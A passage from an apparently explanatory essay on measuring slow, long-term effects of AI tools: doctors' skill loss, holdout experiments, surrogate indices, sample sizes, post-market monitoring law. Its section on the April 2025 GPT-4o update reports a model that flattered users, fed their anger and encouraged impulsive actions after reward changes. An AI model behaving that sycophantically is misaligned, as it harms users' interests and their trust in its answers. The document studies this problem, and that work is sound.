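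A poor result can have more than one cause. The Polish doctors, for example, may have lost skill or may only have searched less carefully. Comparing how they perform on ordinary AI-free days and on an announced test would help show which. Doctors who do badly on ordinary days but well on the test still have the skill, and probably need a different remedy from doctors who do badly on both.

### Holdouts, and how Google measured ad blindness

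Tests without the tool can show that people have changed, but something else may have caused the change. A *holdout* helps identify the cause. It is a group, ideally chosen at random, that the organization keeps on the old arrangement for a long time. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook, which run thousands of experiments a day, keep holdouts to measure the combined longer-term effect of many changes.

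Google used long experiments to study *ad blindness*, in which people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain why running an experiment for months was not enough to measure it. Changing the ads also affects clicks immediately, and that effect varies with the season and with other changes to the page. This variation can easily hide the smaller effect of people slowly learning to ignore ads.

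Their design removes the immediate effect:

1. Google picks two random groups of browsers, shows them the same ads and checks that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group keeps the ordinary ads and the other gets the new arrangement, such as more ads per page.
3. Google then shows both groups the same ads again. Any difference in how often they click must come from their experience in the previous months.

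Suppose that in the third step the first group clicks on 10 of every 1,000 ads and the second group clicks on 9. Then the months of extra ads have made the second group 10 percent less willing to click.

This gives no answer until the experiment ends, so Google added another group that sees the new arrangement for only one day. Each day, it draws a new group from browsers that otherwise get the ordinary ads. On any given day, the one-day group and the long-term group see the same thing and differ only in what they saw before, so Google can measure the blindness as it develops. Across ten changes to the system, people's willingness to click shifted over time and gradually leveled off.

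*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) reports that users became more or less likely to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The paper says this was good for both users and the business, though a short experiment might have suggested the opposite.

The same design would suit AI at work. A hospital group could give an AI tool to a random half of its doctors for a year, then have everyone work without it for a week. Comparing the two groups that week would show how a year of using the tool had affected doctors' unaided skill, separately from how much the tool helps while it is on. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial ended with a phase without the tool, but every doctor in it had used the tool before.

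### How often short experiments mislead

Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, ran a longer test on the music service Pandora. They randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising and kept those assignments fixed for 21 months. Extra ads reduced listening three times as much as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

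They also tried to estimate the effects from ordinary records with several standard statistical methods, but the results were often biased and sometimes got the direction wrong. For example, more ads appeared to reduce paid subscriptions, whereas in the experiment more listeners paid to avoid the ads. An employer that looks only at its own before-and-after records could make the same kinds of error.

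In most cases, though, a short experiment at least gets the direction right. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last from three days to three months, and most of the experts did not think that long-term effects commonly reversed the short-term results. In a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Sigerson and colleagues suspect that published accounts exaggerate how common reversals are because reversals make better stories.

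Reversals do happen when a change affects quality. Facebook removed some of its defenses against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of users who didn't get the change.

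This record is only moderately reassuring about AI. Two months, though long for a Netflix experiment, is a very short time in which to detect skill loss. Nearly all these studies also measure only what people do on the platform, so they would miss effects elsewhere. And the sample of long experiments is biased, because teams usually stop a test early if its results are very good or very bad.

People in an AI holdout may still use an AI tool on their own phones, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. The tool also changes during the study, so the result describes a series of versions. The most serious problem is that the two groups share resources. If programmers stop publishing answers, people in the holdout also have fewer answers to read, so both groups get worse together and the comparison shows no difference.

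### Predicting late results from early ones

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several surrogates. They use older data that include both the surrogates and the eventual outcome to work out how to predict the outcome from the surrogates. They then predict the outcome for both groups in a new, short experiment. The difference between the two average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

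Opportunity Insights' *The Surrogate Index* (2021) describes a test of the method on a job-training experiment in California. After a year and a half, researchers could have used early employment rates as surrogates to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions that the method needs. The groups compared in the new experiment must be alike apart from the treatment, as random assignment makes them on average. The early measurements must capture every way the treatment affects the late outcome. And the link between early and late results must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. That last assumption would be doubtful in an example from a World Bank blog post, where researchers evaluate job training in Guatemala using a prediction based on Mexican records.

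AI tools make the last two assumptions less likely to hold. Before AI, a junior programmer who completed more tasks also got more practice, so in old records high output would be followed by high skill. An AI tool raises output while reducing practice. A surrogate index built on the old records would therefore predict that the tool improves skill, and it would predict a larger improvement the more tasks the tool took over.

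Doctors expected drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack to save lives, because those heartbeats are a sign of danger. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes two trials, in 1989 and 1992, in which the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but more patients died. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the *surrogate paradox* as a situation in which a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the true outcome, even though the two normally improve together.

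Suppose each extra point of user satisfaction usually goes with an extra half point on a later skill test. A new version of a tool raises satisfaction by 4 points, so the forecast is a 2-point gain on the test. But the new version also does work that people used to practice on, which lowers their test scores by 3 points, and satisfaction doesn't reflect this loss. The net result is a 1-point drop in test scores.

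Early measurements can mislead even when they cover every route by which a change affects later results. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden differences between users can affect both early and late results. For example, people with a lot of free time use a service heavily this week and are still using it next year, so its owner may overestimate how much encouraging heavier use this week would help retain users.

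Surrogates can still predict long-term outcomes well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate an effect on 18 months of revenue from the first month of data, and the estimates were indistinguishable from the actual effect. A company can see the payments that add up to revenue from the start, but a loss of unaided skill may not show up in its usual figures. To predict that loss, the company would need to measure the skill itself early, such as with a test without AI after three months.

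Participants in the workshop agreed that even a good surrogate needs checking against at least a few long experiments. They also warned that a surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team optimizes for it. For example, if users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day 7, which raises activity that day without making anyone more likely to stay.

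### Recording the effort that keeps output steady

When a condition declines but output doesn't, people may be working harder to compensate. Suppose a support team resolves 1,000 calls a week with an AI assistant. In the first year, staff correct 50 of the assistant's answers a week at six minutes each, which takes 5 hours. Two years later they still resolve 1,000 calls a week, but they correct 150 answers at ten minutes each, which takes 25 hours. A record of time spent on corrections would reveal this change, which doesn't appear in the number of resolved calls.

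Such a record is easy to keep because many companies already log review time, rework and overtime, but it doesn't show what caused a change. The assistant may have got worse, the staff may have become slower at spotting mistakes, or the easy calls may have stopped coming. The team could find out by saving a few hundred calls from the first year and later giving them again to both the staff and the current assistant. It has to save the calls during that first year, as the missing soil samples from Los Baños show.

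A fall in review time is just as hard to interpret. The AI may be making fewer mistakes, or reviewers may have stopped checking properly. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would show which. Unrecorded evening work would also distort the logs, as in the factory.

Shared knowledge needs separate measurements. New posts on public sites are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of whether people can still find what they need. A more direct check would take a random sample of new problems each year, such as faults in recently released software, and test how many a competent person can solve using only public sources. A yearly series would be far too short for the statistical early-warning signals that ecologists have tried.

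### How many people a test needs

Small declines are hard to detect because people's scores vary for many other reasons. Suppose scores on a test of unaided skill have a standard deviation of 15, and an employer tests a random sample of staff now and a different random sample later. The number of people needed each time is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / d²

where d is the fall the employer wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The last column of the table assumes that skill falls by one point a year.

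| Fall to detect (points) | People needed in each wave | Years until skill has fallen that far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 880 | 2 |
| 5 | about 140 | 5 |
| 10 | about 36 | 10 |

An employer who waits ten years needs to test only 36 people each time. By then the staff have lost five times as much skill as after two years, and some of the people who could have retrained them have retired.

Testing the same people twice requires fewer people. If their two scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 180 people are enough to detect a fall of 2 points. But some will leave between tests, and others will do better the second time because they know the test. To rule out other explanations, the employer would also need to test people who don't use the tool and compare the two changes, which doubles the number needed in each group.

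Yes-or-no outcomes usually need much larger samples. To detect a fall from 28 to 26 percent in the share of colonoscopies that find a growth, a hospital group would need about 7,700 examinations in each period. For a fall from 28 to 22 percent, about the size of the drop in the Polish study, it would need around 810. A single clinic will therefore miss most slow declines unless it pools its results with others.

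### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed update shows that a model can behave badly even when the tracked measures look good. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

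Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the user trial, and released it. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems.

By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment.

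A larger trial of the same kind would not have helped, because if users like agreeable answers, testing with more users only makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The episode isn't an example of erosion, because the model changed within days and the company could restore the old version from a saved copy. The company caught the problem quickly because the change was large and sudden enough for people to notice. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each of 35 updates, users might have got used to it, and each version would have looked normal compared with the one before.

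### The case for feedback over longer periods

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that the problem goes well beyond one update. Developers train models largely on people's immediate reactions to single answers, and so assume that what users prefer now will benefit them later. Denton and colleagues review evidence that this assumption can fail for thinking skills, relationships, emotional life and sense of agency. For example, a chatbot that always agrees may comfort someone after an argument but make them less willing to repair the relationship.

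They would like developers to train models on evidence from whole conversations and from months or years of use. They would still use immediate preferences, which often agree with long-term interests, but they want to find out where the two conflict.

Their own discussion of recommender systems shows why measuring over a longer period isn't enough. Platforms that once optimized for clicks moved to longer-term measures, mostly ones such as whether users were still active months later. A person with a compulsive habit scores very well on that measure. An AI company that trained its models to keep subscribers for a year could make the same mistake.

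Diary studies and surveys that follow people for years are hard to run on a large scale, and their results usually arrive after developers have finished the model. AI is only one influence on a person's life, so researchers can rarely trace a change to a particular model behavior. Someone also has to decide what is good for users who have said they prefer something else. Denton and colleagues recognize this as a problem of paternalism, especially since cultures disagree about what a good life is.

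The argument is stronger as a criticism of current training than as a plan, because it includes no tested method for turning years of evidence into a training signal. Much of the evidence on long-term harm is still thin, as the conflicting colonoscopy studies show. Both problems are reasons to start with measurement, which can begin before anyone decides what a model should do differently.

### What laws and developers track now

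The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty to monitor AI systems after sale. Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to have a monitoring plan. They must collect and analyze data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the law. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

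Article 72 is mainly about the AI system itself, so a provider could show that its diagnostic tool was as accurate as ever without checking whether doctors had become worse at catching its errors. The Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, which comes closer to addressing a supporting condition. But it doesn't require them to test every few years whether those people are still competent. Ordinary chatbots and coding assistants usually fall outside the high-risk category.

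In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI risk management framework. It calls for plans to monitor AI systems after deployment and collect feedback from users. An organization could choose to include in its plan tests of how well people perform without AI.

Organizations have few published measures to choose from for monitoring AI systems over the long term. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 257 papers and collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles. Most assess the model or its output at a single moment. Only a few of the papers, which tracked energy use or carbon emissions, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring. The main database search ended in August 2023, so the review misses most of the work on current chatbots.

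Developers have begun to study users directly, but the studies have been short. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomized trial of chatbot use that measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. These are the right kind of outcome, but the trial lasted only four weeks. Shen and Tamkin's trial measured what programmers had learned from a single session.

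Some of the best records come from institutions that were measuring skill for other reasons. Norway's polyp registry, for example, could track doctors' unaided skill for decades at little extra cost if it also recorded whether the AI tool was on.

### Cost, privacy and new targets

A large employer can afford the tests themselves. Two waves of 880 people, at two hours each, take about 3,500 hours, or roughly two years of one person's working time. A clinic with 20 doctors couldn't do this alone, so professional bodies or regulators would have to organize it. Neither the clinic nor the company that sells it the tool has a strong reason to pay, because most of the benefit goes to future patients and to other clinics that hire the same doctors.

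Protecting privacy makes monitoring less efficient. In the earlier example, following the same people takes about 180 participants, but it requires a record of each person's scores, which an employer could use to decide whom to dismiss. Anonymous samples avoid that risk but require about 880 people in each wave. Google measured ad blindness only for whole groups, which suggests that useful results don't always require a file on each person. Tracking chatbot use is more sensitive because conversations can include medical, legal and family matters.

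A holdout may deprive people of something useful. If an AI tool helps doctors find more cancers, keeping it from some patients for years would be hard to defend. Holdouts can also expose people to something harmful, as Facebook's did by giving users more clickbait. An organization could introduce a tool to different departments at different times. That allows a fair comparison only until the last department gets the tool, which is probably long before any slow damage appears.

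Regular days without AI are a good compromise where unaided work is safe. They allow continued measurement of unaided performance without permanently excluding anyone from using AI, and they preserve some skill. In Caosun and Aral's model, if someone uses AI for half their work, making one day in ten AI-free would raise their long-run skill from 50 to 55 percent of full potential.

Any of these measurements could itself become a target. A hospital ranked on its doctors' results without AI would have reason to coach them for the test or send only its best doctors. Unpredictable cases and an outside examiner would help, as they do in schools. Keeping individual results from managers would also help, because doctors would then have nothing to gain from hiding a decline.

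But removing all the consequences would make the results easy to ignore. OpenAI overruled its testers when their doubts conflicted with good numbers, and managers at Texas City had received written warnings before the explosion. Organizations could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which results would make them act and what they would do. For example, a hospital might commit to doubling its AI-free days if average unaided scores fell by 3 points. Rismani and colleagues found that only about 27 percent of the measures in their review had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.
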